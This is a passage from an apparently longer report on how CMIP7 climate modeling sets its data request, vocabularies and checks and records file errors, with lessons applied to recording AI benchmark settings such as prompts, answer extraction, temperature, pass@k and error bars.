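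CMIP7 draws its permitted values from two collections. The larger one defines the terms for all supported phases of CMIP and some related projects, and the smaller one selects those that apply to CMIP7. CMIP explains that a tool called EsgVoc combines them so that projects can share a definition without accepting every term. CMIP uses EsgVoc to rebuild CMOR's vocabulary file every day around midnight UTC. The daily files have no release numbers, so a center has to cite the date and the identifier of the change on GitHub to show which names were valid on a given day.

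LLNL removed PrePARE from CMOR in version 3.13. Its replacement is an add-on to the IOOS Compliance Checker, an existing program for checking scientific data files. The old system was hard to maintain because it consisted of several programs with overlapping checks. According to CMIP, the new one has three levels of checks. A file must pass the mandatory checks to be valid, warnings identify problems that the center should correct, and optional checks are for information only.

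The files must also have an internal layout that lets users read part of the data over the internet without downloading the whole file. Among other things, each block of data must hold at least 4 mebibytes (about four million bytes). A program called cmip7repack rearranges files into this layout without changing any values or attributes.

Before publishing, a center must also document its model and register the grids on which it reports data. Each grid gets a number, such as g121 in the file name above, and human reviewers check the model documentation. CMIP (2026) advised centers to start about a month before preparing their data and asked them to supply reviewers to speed up the process. Asked whether these steps would keep out groups with few resources, CMIP acknowledged the burden but argued that researchers make much more use of data that are ready for analysis. It based this on its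 experience of serving data and gave no figures.

CMIP planned to open the archive to CMIP7 data on May 11, 2026, then moved the date to June 1, and announced on June 4 that it was ready. Data must pass the mandatory checks to be published, and ESGF may remove data that fail them. In February, CMIP still described the checking software as a beta version with only limited testing on CMIP7 samples.

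Corrections continued after the archive opened. The data request, from which CMIP generates the CMOR tables, reached version 1.2.2.5 on July 17. CMOR 3.15.3, released in August, fixed a fault that could put duplicate or false times into some files of instantaneous values (LLNL, *CMOR 3.15.3 released!!!*, 2026). Centers that had already written such files with an earlier version would need to check them.

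By September 21, the date of its user guide, CMOR had reached version 3.16.0, but the guide still described the CMIP7 vocabularies as under development. Taylor and colleagues expect 11 of the lists, including those for frequencies, regions and the parts of the branded names, to stay fixed for the rest of CMIP7, and the others to grow as centers register. The spelling of the new names was not entirely settled either. In the July notes to the data request, some end in "glb" and others in "GLB".

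## The CMIP data request: how modelers agree on what to report

CF and CMOR govern how a center describes its data, but centers also need to agree on which data to save. If one center keeps daily rainfall and another keeps only monthly means, researchers can't compare the heaviest day of rain in the two models, even if both centers publish correctly formatted files. Saving everything a model computes would take far too much storage. CMIP therefore maintains the data request, a database that lists the variables researchers want from each experiment and why they want them.

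Centers choose how much of the request to supply, and their choices varied widely for CMIP6. Juckes, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling*, examined the historical simulation and found that 25 models each had at least 390 published variables, but only 57 variables were available from all 25.

Such gaps matter most to people who need several variables at once. In an example from Juckes and colleagues, a drought indicator needs monthly rainfall, runoff and evaporation, and a growing-season indicator needs daily rainfall, cloud cover and temperature extremes. For the historical simulation and two future scenarios, 34 models had the data for the first indicator and 27 for the second, but only 20 had the data for both.

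A common file format for AI results would likewise not determine what testers save. One tester might save only the overall score, and another might save every prompt and answer. Both files could be valid, but only the second would let a reader check how the harness extracted the answers.

### From 30 variables to 2,000

CMIP's first two phases requested so few variables that one institute could collect all the output. Mackallah and colleagues give these figures for the growth since then (CMIP skipped the number 4):

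| Phase | Variables requested | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 and CMIP2 | about 30 | a steady present-day climate, then changing carbon dioxide |
| CMIP3 | 143 (high priority) | 12 |
| CMIP5 | 986 | about 120 |
| CMIP6 | 2,063 | 294 |
| CMIP7 | 1,968 | 98 so far |

For CMIP6, Mackallah and colleagues give 322 experiments in their history of the project and 294 in their comparison of the two databases. The table uses 294 because that figure counts the same kind of database entry as the 98 for CMIP7. Juckes and colleagues count variables differently, giving 118 for CMIP3 and 970 for CMIP5, but the growth is clear with either method.

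The data request counts monthly and daily temperature as two variables, so CMIP7's 1,968 variables describe only 1,163 physical quantities. CMIP5 added many variables because it brought in models with a carbon cycle. CMIP6 collected requests from 23 intercomparison projects, each with its own scientific questions. These projects sent their lists to the request's developers with little joint discussion.

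The number of requested variables had been growing, but it fell by 4.6% in CMIP7. The contents changed more than the total did, since 530 of the variables are new. The total counts about 130 variables twice, once for the whole globe and once for the area south of 30°S, and a center that supplies the global version can skip the regional one.

### One variable in the database

The CMIP7 database connects each quantity to a purpose in five steps. Daily mean air temperature near the surface can serve as an example:

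| Level | Example | What it adds | Number in CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical parameter | tas | the quantity, with its CF standard name and unit | 1,163 |
| Variable | daily mean of tas over the globe | sampling in space and time | 1,968 |
| Variable group | baseline_daily | other variables that the same users need, and a priority | 188 |
| Opportunity | Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling | the intended use and the case for it | 46 |
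| Experiment group | historical | the experiments from which users need the data | 31 |

CMIP's database record for the daily variable, *Near-Surface Air Temperature*, supplements "tas" with a daily frequency, an average over both the day and the grid cell, and a height, normally two meters. It also marks the variable as part of the baseline list.

An Opportunity is a stated use that justifies a request. It connects variable groups to experiment groups, so a center can see what to save, in which experiments, and for whom. CMIP's *Baseline Climate Variables for Earth System Modelling* connects four groups of widely used variables to the historical simulation, the future scenarios, and two sets of standard experiments. CMIP6 also recorded 90 objectives, but users could not easily see the entries that tied variables to experiments.

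The same quantity can enter the request by several routes. CMIP's *Impacts and Adaptation, Climate Services* describes a group of ten hourly variables, including temperature, rainfall, sunlight, and wind at 100 meters. People who model power grids, water supplies or health risks often need only a few surface variables, but at short intervals. Until now, many have had to use daily or monthly data, or rely on the few models that supplied more frequent data.

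The full list, CMIP's *opportunities*, ranges from glaciers and sea ice to aviation, public health and the study of past climates. One entry, CMIP's *Agriculture and Food System Impacts*, has ten variable groups, which researchers would use to project crop yields, water needs and food prices. One run per model is the minimum, and ten would be desirable.

Combining 46 such entries by hand would be hard for a modeling center, so a Python package does it. The center chooses the Opportunities it wants to support, and the software merges them into one list of variables for each experiment, ordered by priority. It can also estimate the storage required.

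Proposers also have to justify the resources they ask for. *Clouds, circulation and climate sensitivity* acknowledges that it requests a large number of variables. It argues that the burden is manageable because many of them are already on the baseline list and it requests three-dimensional data no more than once a month. A modeling center can check these claims against the database.

Other justifications are less helpful. The justification for CMIP's *Dynamical Downscaling Soil (CORDEX)* group is that regional climate models need soil temperature and moisture at high frequency and at specified depths, but both variables in the group are monthly. A center that read only this entry would not know whether supplying these monthly variables would meet the need.

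### Priorities and the core list

In CMIP6, 1,206 of about 2,060 variables had top priority by default, which gave little guidance to a center that could supply only a few hundred. According to Juckes and colleagues, only two models supplied half or more of the top-priority variables.

CMIP7 has four levels, which representatives of the different research fields agreed on in November 2024:

| Priority | Meaning |
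|---|---|
| Core | baseline variables, which centers should produce for all experiments |
| High | variables that an Opportunity needs to be viable |
| Medium | extra information that would let researchers go further |
| Low | more speculative variables, useful if a center happens to have them |

Proposers assign a priority to each variable group, and a variable can belong to several groups, so the same variable may be essential for one use and only helpful for another. A center that has decided which Opportunities to support can take this into account.

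The core is the 135 variables on the baseline list. Despite the definition in the table, Mackallah and colleagues say that CMIP requests only 97 of them from every experiment and every run. The other 38 take up a lot of storage, so CMIP asks for them only where someone has made a clear case, and only for some runs and years.

Juckes and colleagues proposed calling a variable high-volume if 10,000 simulated years of it would take up more than 1,500 gigabytes, uncompressed, on a one-degree grid. A map on that grid has 360 × 180 values of four bytes each, or about 0.26 megabytes. Near-surface temperature would need about 31 gigabytes as monthly means, 950 as daily means and 23,000 as hourly values. Their list had 35 high-volume variables, three fewer than CMIP7's.

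To choose the baseline variables, Juckes and colleagues began with the 1,206 that had top priority in CMIP6. They ranked these separately by the volume of data downloaded, the number of files downloaded, and the number of models that had supplied the variable, then gave each variable the best of its three ranks. The top 125, together with supporting data such as cell areas, made a shortlist of 147. After consulting the community, the team removed 27 and added 15.

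In early 2024 the team discovered that the download figures exaggerated the demand for certain variables because the archive's log files had recorded some failed downloads as successful. Based on the corrected figures, the team replaced four variables.

Some people raised a more basic objection during the consultation, that this method favors past needs over future ones. Users can download only what centers have published, so a useful variable that few centers saved would have done badly on all three measures. Juckes and colleagues defend the list by noting that it contains 80% of the CMIP3 high-priority variables that are still relevant. Those variables may have remained valuable for 20 years, but centers may also keep saving them, and users keep downloading them, out of habit. The list is easier to defend as a common minimum, which is what it is meant to guarantee. It deliberately leaves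 out atmospheric chemistry and the carbon cycle, for which researchers need additional variables.

The target is for 90% of models to supply 90% of the baseline variables that are not high-volume. Juckes and colleagues also suggest that centers choose a reason from a standard list when they leave out a variable. Users could then tell whether the model cannot produce the variable or the center did not save it. An AI evaluation record could likewise include a standard reason for a missing temperature setting, which may be unknown, secret or irrelevant to the test.

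### How researchers negotiated the list

Five volunteer teams compiled the CMIP7 request: one each for the atmosphere, the Earth system, land and land ice, the ocean and sea ice, and impacts and adaptation. CMIP recruited them through open calls between October 2023 and March 2024. The impacts team brought in people who work on farming, fisheries, energy, cities and health, many of whom use climate data without running climate models.

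CMIP then held three public consultations, which it announced to more than 1,500 people. In the first, from August 5 to October 18, 2024, anyone could propose variables and Opportunities. CORDEX (2024) encouraged its community to take part but reminded people that their requests would create work for modeling groups. In the second, which began on December 6, centers and intercomparison projects reviewed version 1.0, and centers indicated which Opportunities they would favor. The third, from January 30 to March 17, 2025, was supposed to make the request stable enough for centers to start their simulations.

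Between these rounds, the teams merged overlapping Opportunities and settled disputes. One dispute was over whether to drop albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Users can calculate it from incoming and reflected radiation, and many models do not define it well. But sea ice researchers argued that the albedo of ice-covered ocean is an established quantity in climate observation. The teams decided to allow albedo in exceptional cases, with a precise definition each time.

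For CMIP7, the atmosphere team also changed the heights at which centers report some atmospheric variables. CMIP6 had requested some variables at seven or eight pressure levels and others at 19. The team moved the daily and monthly variables from the shorter sets to the 19-level set. A variable that used to have eight levels now takes up more than twice as much space, but centers have fewer versions to prepare. Data at shorter intervals stayed on fewer levels because the extra volume would have been too great.

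### Why requests for short periods failed

CMIP6 tried to save storage by requesting some variables for only part of a simulation. For example, a center might save three-hourly surface temperature for only three years of a 165-year simulation, which would cut that output by 98%.

Mackallah and colleagues consulted the centers and found that many did not comply. Switching the output on and off for a short period took extra work, so these centers either saved the variable for the whole simulation or did not save it at all. The first choice did not reduce storage, and the second left users without the data. Mackallah and colleagues do not report how many centers made each choice.

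For CMIP7, the organizers recommended such periods, now called time subsets, only for the Opportunities with the most data, and five Opportunities use them. CMIP (2025) also made them optional, so centers can ignore them unless they need to save space. The rule is still complicated, with 39 periods defined in the database, up from 33 for CMIP6. The agriculture researchers ask for complete simulations but list five fallback combinations of years in order of preference.

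The original rule saved storage, but the centers were shorter on staff time. A comparable mistake in AI testing would be to request transcripts for only some test items when evaluators' software can easily save all of them or none.

### Twelve versions in 21 months

After CMIP6, centers asked for fewer versions of the request and a clearer timetable. The organizers planned three main releases. They eventually published twelve versions:

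| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2024 | 1.0alpha | illustrative content only |
| October 21, 2024 | 1.0beta | draft for comments from centers |
| November 22, 2024 | 1.0 | first full release, with significant gaps |
| January 30, 2025 | 1.1 | fewer requests for short periods |
| April 1, 2025 | 1.2 | final scope, originally meant to be the last version |
| April 26, 2025 | 1.2.1 | provisional branded names |
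| July 25, 2025 | 1.2.2 | first version used to produce data |
| September 26, 2025 | 1.2.2.1 | withdrawn because of errors |
| September 30, 2025 | 1.2.2.2 | final branded names, first CMOR tables for CMIP7 |
| December 18, 2025 | 1.2.2.3 | final names for the scenario experiments |
| June 5, 2026 | 1.2.2.4 | two new carbon cycle variables |
| July 17, 2026 | 1.2.2.5 | corrected experiment names |

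CMIP replaced version 1.2.2.1 after four days. Most of the later changes were small, and CMIP estimated that version 1.2.2.4 affected less than 1% of the variables. CMIP's infrastructure panel saw an advantage in frequent releases because centers would get corrections sooner.

A new third number in the request's version is supposed to mean a change that could disrupt a center's work, and a new fourth number a harmless fix. Version 1.2.2.5 was numbered as a harmless fix, but it changed four sea ice variables from mid-month snapshots to start-of-month snapshots, six weeks after the archive had opened to CMIP7 data. A center that had saved only the mid-month values could not calculate the new ones from them, so it might have to repeat part of a simulation or leave the variables out.

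### Was the wide consultation worth its cost?

Mackallah and colleagues argue that it was. The teams discussed the needs of different fields together, whereas the CMIP6 projects had mostly submitted separate lists. Centers now get a reason for each request, and users can find out early which data to expect. More people also know how to put together a request, a skill that was once limited to a few specialists.

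These judgments come from the organizers of the process. The clearest improvement is the request's structure, which now has a small core and a written purpose for everything else. Consultation did not shorten the request much, which is unsurprising because inviting more users tends to bring in more demands. Whether the priorities succeed will depend on what centers publish. Mackallah and colleagues note that the vast majority of requested variables eventually reach the archive, but a variable can get there even if only a few models provide it, so the 90% target is a better test.

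The work fell largely on volunteers. Institutions had to lend skilled staff to a project whose decisions they did not control, and Mackallah and colleagues call the administrative burden the main obstacle to effective consultation. Short deadlines limited how much useful feedback people could give. Work on every version up to July 2025 took longer than planned, and the organizers often released what they had on the promised date and corrected it later. They consider the delay tolerable because most modeling centers were running late too.

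Unclear ownership added to the work. One team managed the data request, another the controlled vocabularies, and others the archive and the checking software. The vocabulary team started work only in early 2025, after version 1.0 of the request had been released. The original database design did not include branded names, so the request team had to add them later. After version 1.2, reviews by the vocabulary team and the infrastructure panel led to many change requests.

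Mackallah and colleagues warn that, without clear ownership, researchers could lose access to published versions of the request. They want CMIP to settle who owns each part before the next stage, when individual projects will be able to add their own requests without the full consultation. The CMIP Panel approved the idea of such additions in July 2023, provided they follow the technical rules. How the process will work in practice is still undecided and depends on funding and how many projects want to take part.

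## What archives and users show about the climate conventions

Climate scientists compared models successfully before they had common file formats. In the late 1980s, the FANGIO project examined why models disagreed about how much the planet would warm. Participants applied the same change in sea surface temperature to 19 versions of atmospheric models and concluded that clouds caused most of the disagreement. The comparison required only a few quantities, mostly global averages, according to Durack and colleagues. Researchers can check the units of a few numbers by hand, so a shared format would have added little.

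The first Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project requested monthly means of 32 variables over ten years. Modeling centers sent their output to LLNL in several formats, on hard drives or over the internet, and staff there converted it to a single format for registered research teams to download. These teams therefore had uniform data long before the modeling centers shared a standard, but they depended on one institute for the conversion. That was manageable for an archive of about one gigabyte. By 1997, the intercomparison archives held tens of thousands of files from dozens of model versions, and the variety of formats and names was hindering researchers.

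CMIP3 made the modeling centers responsible for converting their output. It fixed the names and order of the coordinates and required "cell_methods", which is optional in CF. A researcher could now write one program to read every model's output. The archive grew to 39,000 gigabytes, far more than LLNL could easily have converted for the centers.

### Growth in use, and what else changed

By 2009, users had downloaded 470 terabytes from CMIP3, twelve times the size of the archive. Scientists outside the project had rarely evaluated the models together before, but now they did so routinely. Each phase of CMIP has an overview paper, and Durack and colleagues counted its citations in December 2024:

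| Phase | Format | Data, without copies | Citations of the overview paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | CF, netCDF-3 | 39 terabytes | over 2,200 |
| CMIP5 | CF, netCDF-4 "classic" | 1,500 terabytes | over 11,000 |
| CMIP6 | CF, netCDF-4 | over 16,000 terabytes | over 6,000 |

The CMIP6 paper is newer, so it has had less time to collect citations. The phases before CMIP3 attracted far less interest, but there are no download records from them to compare with CMIP3's.

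Durack and colleagues consider CF's stability and the software that can read it fundamental to the wide use of CMIP data. They know the history well, but many of them built the system they are assessing, and two were among CF's five original developers.

Any of several other changes in CMIP3 could have attracted users even if the files had stayed in their old formats. CMIP3 opened its data to anyone, whereas earlier phases had served registered projects. It included CMIP's first simulations of the twentieth century, which researchers could compare directly with observations. It had 12 experiments instead of two, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) drew on the results for its 2007 assessment.

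The growth from CMIP3 to CMIP5 is even harder to credit to the format. Both phases used CF and netCDF, though CMIP5 had stricter rules for naming files. Yet the CMIP5 paper has about five times as many citations as the CMIP3 paper. CMIP5 also offered more experiments, models with a carbon cycle, and predictions for the next few decades. The common format probably made it easier to serve the new users, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they came.

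Public money also helped. The US Department of Energy founded the intercomparison program at LLNL in 1989 and paid for the first online system that distributed CMIP data. The European Commission supported a project that coordinated the work of 30 institutions from 2009 to 2023. But in 2013, the developers of ESGF, the current archive network, did not expect money for its day-to-day operation.

No group of centers ran the same experiments with similar funding and equally open output but without a common format, so the effect of the conventions can't be isolated. CMIP's growth is therefore weak evidence that a shared format alone would make AI evaluation results more widely used.

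### What download counts miss

Lavoie, Carreric and colleagues, in *CMIP6 data usage* (2026), analyzed 236.7 million downloads of CMIP6 data between January 2018 and January 2025, totaling about 41,000 terabytes. That is roughly 2.6 times the size of the archive, not counting copies. The ratio for CMIP3 was twelve, but the drop does not show that interest fell, because the CMIP6 logs cover only some of the data centers and a national archive that downloads a file once can serve many researchers.

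Differences in how centers divide their files also distort the download counts. The European model EC-Earth3 has one file for each simulated year, so near-surface temperature from 1850 to 2014 takes 165 files. The American model CESM2 stores the same period in either one file or four. Downloading these data for one run of each model therefore adds 165 to EC-Earth3's count and at most four to CESM2's. This may partly explain why EC-Earth3 has by far the most downloads of any model. Data citations don't give a clearer picture, since Lavoie and colleagues found only 35 for EC-Earth.

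The statistics are more informative about which variables people seldom download. For just over a quarter of 1,811 variables, the archive holds more data than users have downloaded. A correct label does not make a variable useful, and following the conventions takes a modeling center about as much effort for an unpopular variable as for a popular one.

Use is also very uneven. Users in China made 69 million of the downloads and users in the United States made 40 million, while users in many countries in Africa and Central Asia made fewer than 1,000 per country. Countries in the Global South are more likely to use the Copernicus Climate Change Service, a European provider that lets people select a region before they download. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that this suits users with fewer resources. For a researcher with a slow connection and little storage, smaller downloads may matter more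 than better metadata.

### The 2022 survey

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) surveyed the CMIP community in early 2022. It announced the survey in an open call, *CMIP6 Community Survey*, which it asked people to share widely, and set a final deadline of March 14. The questionnaire, *CMIP Community next steps survey*, combined five-point satisfaction scales with open questions about what had gone well or badly.

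*CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) reports that 85% of the survey's 318 responses came from high-income countries. Europe accounted for 48% of responses and North America for 24%. Only 11% came from Asia, although China alone accounts for 29% of the downloads that Lavoie and colleagues counted. Participation was voluntary, and people who had given up on CMIP data had little reason to respond. The survey is therefore better at identifying problems than at measuring how common they are.

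Of the respondents who gave an opinion on the core CMIP6 experiments, 87% were satisfied or very satisfied with the choice of experiments and 78% with the core variables. Respondents wanted to keep a formal data request but found the existing one too long, too complex and hard to interpret. They also wanted it released earlier and with fewer changes.

Some felt that too many variables had top priority. According to Mackallah and colleagues, others said that important ocean variables were missing, or wanted data at shorter intervals to study climate impacts.

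The survey provides less information about file formats. In the results O'Rourke presents, the questions about satisfaction with format concern the forcing data that go into the models, not the output. Comments about the output describe the considerable burden on the centers of processing their data to meet the standards. O'Rourke notes that this burden may have kept some groups from taking part but does not estimate the hours or costs involved.

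The most common complaint was about the protocol. Forcing data, such as records of greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, arrived late, and 45% of respondents were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the delay. CMIP6 was the first phase to coordinate these data centrally for most outside influences on the climate. In CMIP5, the American models GFDL-CM3 and GISS-E2 used different datasets for the sun, volcanoes and land use, even though their output followed the same conventions. Central coordination removed much of this difference, but it also meant that one late dataset could delay many centers at once. A shared set of prompts or tools for AI evaluations would carry the same risk.

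### Errors in published files

Durack and colleagues list 122 reported problems for CMIP3, 84 for CMIP5 and 462 for CMIP6. Reports per terabyte of archived data fell from about three in CMIP3 to 0.03 in CMIP6. This drop does not by itself show how much the data improved, because one report can concern a single file or a center's entire output. In CMIP3, a bug in one center's model led to the retraction of all its simulations.

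Many errors also go unreported. IPSL's *ESGF Errata Service overview* describes an "unspoken rule" that a center should register a problem whenever it replaces or withdraws a dataset, but fewer than a quarter of the CMIP6 modeling groups used the service. The design document, WCRP's *CMIP6 Errata System*, asked each institute to assign people to manage reports and link the reports to new versions of the data. This was extra work for data managers who were already short of time, and in the survey, centers called the documentation and errata systems burdensome and complicated. Since July 2023, users have also been able to submit reports, which the center responsible for the data reviews.

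Corrections in analysis software reveal further errors. ESMValTool compares climate models with observations, and its *Fixing data* explains that the program can repair known faults in particular datasets as it loads them. Safety CLI, a software security service, reproduces a change log that names some of the models concerned. For CMIP5, LLNL's *CMIP5 Data Issues* lists errors with advice for users. The examples in the table below come from these sources, and the last column gives a check that could find each error.

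| Error | Listed by | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Sea ice from three models as a fraction instead of a percentage | LLNL | compare the unit with the table, and see whether the highest value is near 1 or 100 |
| Sea level that returns to its starting value in each new file (GISS) | LLNL | compare the end of one file with the start of the next |
| Wrong unit for cloud cover (CIESM and FIO-ESM-2-0) | Safety CLI | the same as for sea ice |
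| Missing height of two meters (GFDL-CM4 and KIOST-ESM) | Safety CLI | look for each required coordinate |
| Vertical axis named "lev" instead of "plev" | ESMValTool | compare the name with the table |
| Cloud water that includes liquid but leaves out ice | ESMValTool | compare with other cloud variables, if the center saved them |

The missing height and the misnamed axis are the easiest errors to find, because a program only has to compare the file with a list. The sea ice error can escape a simple range check, since a fraction such as 0.6 is also a valid percentage. An AI accuracy of 0.637 in a field meant for percentages would pass the same kind of check. Each sea level file looks normal by itself, and the error appears only when someone joins the files and gets a sawtooth curve. The cloud water error is the hardest to find, because the numbers are plausible and the label is correct for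 the quantity the center was supposed to save.

CMOR stops some errors before they reach the archive. E3SM describes how CMOR rejected a file of cloud data because it contained "NaN", a marker for the result of an invalid calculation. The modelers replaced these markers with CMIP's official missing value before trying again.

Lavoie and colleagues also found downloads of files whose labels contradicted CMIP's vocabulary. One example combined "tos", the short name for sea surface temperature, with the table for monthly atmospheric data. Such files accounted for 782,830 downloads (0.3% of all logged downloads) and about 1,000 terabytes (2.4% of the volume). This count includes only files with impossible combinations of labels, not those with valid labels and wrong numbers.

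Different groups of users wrote separate "fixer tools" that do the same job for these files. ETH Zurich keeps a reprocessed CMIP6 archive in which, as Brunner explains, each file lists the corrections applied, the issues still open and the version of the code that produced it. CEDA holds a list of corrections for the Copernicus service that includes code to add a missing height of two meters, much like the repair in ESMValTool.

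These repairs are the best available evidence of what the conventions achieve. One program can read all the files that follow the rules, but when a file breaks a rule, someone has to notice the problem, find the right value and write code for that dataset, and other groups may repeat the work. This comparison supports the claim that the conventions save users labor, but it does not measure how much science they made possible.

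### A chlorophyll error from discovery to correction

Chlorophyll in seawater indicates how much microscopic plant life the water contains, which matters to people who model fish stocks. IPSL published chlorophyll data from its model IPSL-CM6A-LR that were 1,000 times too high. ISIMIP, a project that supplies climate data to researchers who study impacts, transferred the data to its own grid with the error intact and passed them on as input for fisheries models.

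Dividing the values by 1,000 brought them into good agreement with other models, which showed the size of the error. ISIMIP posted a notice naming the five affected datasets, which cover the historical simulation, the control run and three future scenarios, and linked it to the official errata entry. The notice applies to versions from before January 26, 2023, and ISIMIP has marked the problem as resolved. It rated the severity as low and allowed researchers to keep using the affected data. That is reasonable for researchers who know about the error, because they can divide by 1,000, but a fisheries model run on the uncorrected values would start with far too much food in the ocean.

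The factor of 1,000 suggests that someone confused grams with kilograms. If the unit label was right and only the numbers were wrong, the CMIP6 checker PrePARE would have missed the mistake, because it did not compare values with physical limits. CMOR can make that comparison, but IPSL uses XIOS instead.

An automatic check could still have caught the error. An upper limit for chlorophyll would probably have been enough, since the highest values in the file were also 1,000 times too high. The archive could also compare each new file's global average with those of models it already holds, and flag the file if they differ by more than, say, a factor of 20. This is easy to automate because all the files are supposed to use the same unit, and nobody has to set a limit for each variable in advance. It would not work for the first center's file for a variable, because there would be nothing to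 compare it with.

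## Experiments on prompts, sampling and scoring in AI evaluations

An unusually low AI score is harder to interpret than an unusually high chlorophyll value, since the cause could be the model, the prompt, or how the harness parsed the answers. Controlled comparisons that change one setting at a time can separate these causes.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measure how evaluation settings affect scores on eight cybersecurity tests. For settings that apply after the model has answered, such as the rule for extracting the answer, they rescore stored outputs, so any change in the score comes from the new setting. For earlier settings, such as the prompt, they must generate new answers, which can also differ by chance. Evaluation records should therefore include raw outputs, so that anyone can try a different scoring rule later without running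 the model again.

### Prompts and answer extraction

The LLaMA 65B case dates from 2023 and involved three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM, and an early version of the LM Evaluation Harness from the research lab EleutherAI. Hugging Face found that each had its own rule for a correct answer:

| Program | The model gets the point if | LLaMA 65B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | the right letter is more probable than the other three letters | 63.6% | 26.2% |
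| HELM | it produces the right letter, out of all possible tokens | 63.7% | 25.6% |
| LM Evaluation Harness | the right letter plus the full text of that answer is the most probable of the four | 48.8% | 33.3% |

The third rule multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can score lower than a short one even if the model gives a higher probability to the long answer's letter. LLaMA 65B scored far lower under this rule, but GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored higher, so no fixed correction would work for both models.

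The LM Evaluation Harness also used a different prompt, which left out the opening line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. Because the prompt and the rule changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap. EleutherAI's contributors later updated the harness to match the original code, so different versions of the harness can give conflicting MMLU scores. A record needs the harness version, the prompt as sent, and the rule for reading the answer.

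Current models usually write out their answers, and a program has to find the final answer in the text. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a test of 1,324 hard math problems on which models had to introduce their result with the words "Final answer is". The old program often gave no credit to models that put the result in a box instead, which might be defensible in a test of following instructions, but this test was meant to measure math ability. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. A new program raised the average score of 3,751 models by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled.

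Rigid scoring can also make models look more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when it was scored by the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model graded them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The second method changed both how the model answered and how it was scored, so the grader may not account for the whole drop. On MATH, a program that recognized equivalent formulas gave almost as stable a ranking of models as the AI grader did.

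Some individual answers still depended on the prompt template. Human graders checked 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. These changes partly cancel out in an average, but anyone comparing two runs question by question still needs the exact prompt.

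The choice of extraction rule usually has little effect on a score, but occasionally the effect is very large. In the cybersecurity tests, switching the rule changed the score of a typical affected model by 1.3 points, but in the worst case by 79.7 points. Berriche and colleagues found a similar failure with a stop sequence, a string at which the software cuts off the model's output. RedSage-Bench stops at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it gets to an answer, so its answers came back empty. Removing the stop sequence, allowing enough tokens and stripping out the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. A results format therefore needs a field for the stop sequence and another for the number of empty or unreadable answers, which would have exposed this failure immediately.

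The record should also give the rule for counting unreadable answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives 20 unreadable answers scores 60% if the tester counts those answers as wrong and 75% if the tester leaves them out.

### Temperature and the number of attempts

To apply a temperature T, the software divides the model's raw score for each token by T before converting the scores to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 makes them 67% and 33%. At T = 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

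The effect of temperature (T) on a score depends on the model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times at each setting on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at T = 1 and 20.4% at T = 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at T = 0.2 and 63.8% at T = 0, a difference well within the noise. Readers can't use results from other models to estimate the effect of an unreported temperature, so temperature needs its own field.

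The number of attempts and the rule for combining them can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent:

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of credit |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 0.3 | 30% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 1 − 0.7⁵ | 83.2% |
| At least three successes in five | 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ | 16.3% |
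| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 0.3⁵ | 0.2% |

The third row shows majority voting, in which the harness draws several answers and submits the most common one. Three correct answers out of five are always enough, and two can be enough if the wrong answers differ from each other, so 16.3% is a minimum. Pass@5 is meaningful only if someone can recognize the successful attempt. Software tests can identify a successful code repair, but a person who asks a factual question five times may not know which answer to believe.

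These formulas don't work on a test's average score, because some tasks are much harder than others. With a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If the agent had that same chance of solving every task, pass@5 would be 87.9% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

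The record should therefore give the number of attempts, m, and the number of successes, c, for each task. The estimate of pass@k for a task is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. A task with one success in four attempts has an estimated pass@2 of 50%, because three of the six possible pairs include the success. The score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

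Even very high scores depend on the scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try. The questions came from originals that at least one model had failed, so these figures probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions.

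### Error bars and repeated runs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger pool. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. On 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

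Questions are often not independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.44 to 1.34. To do the calculation, a reader needs a field that shows which questions belong together.

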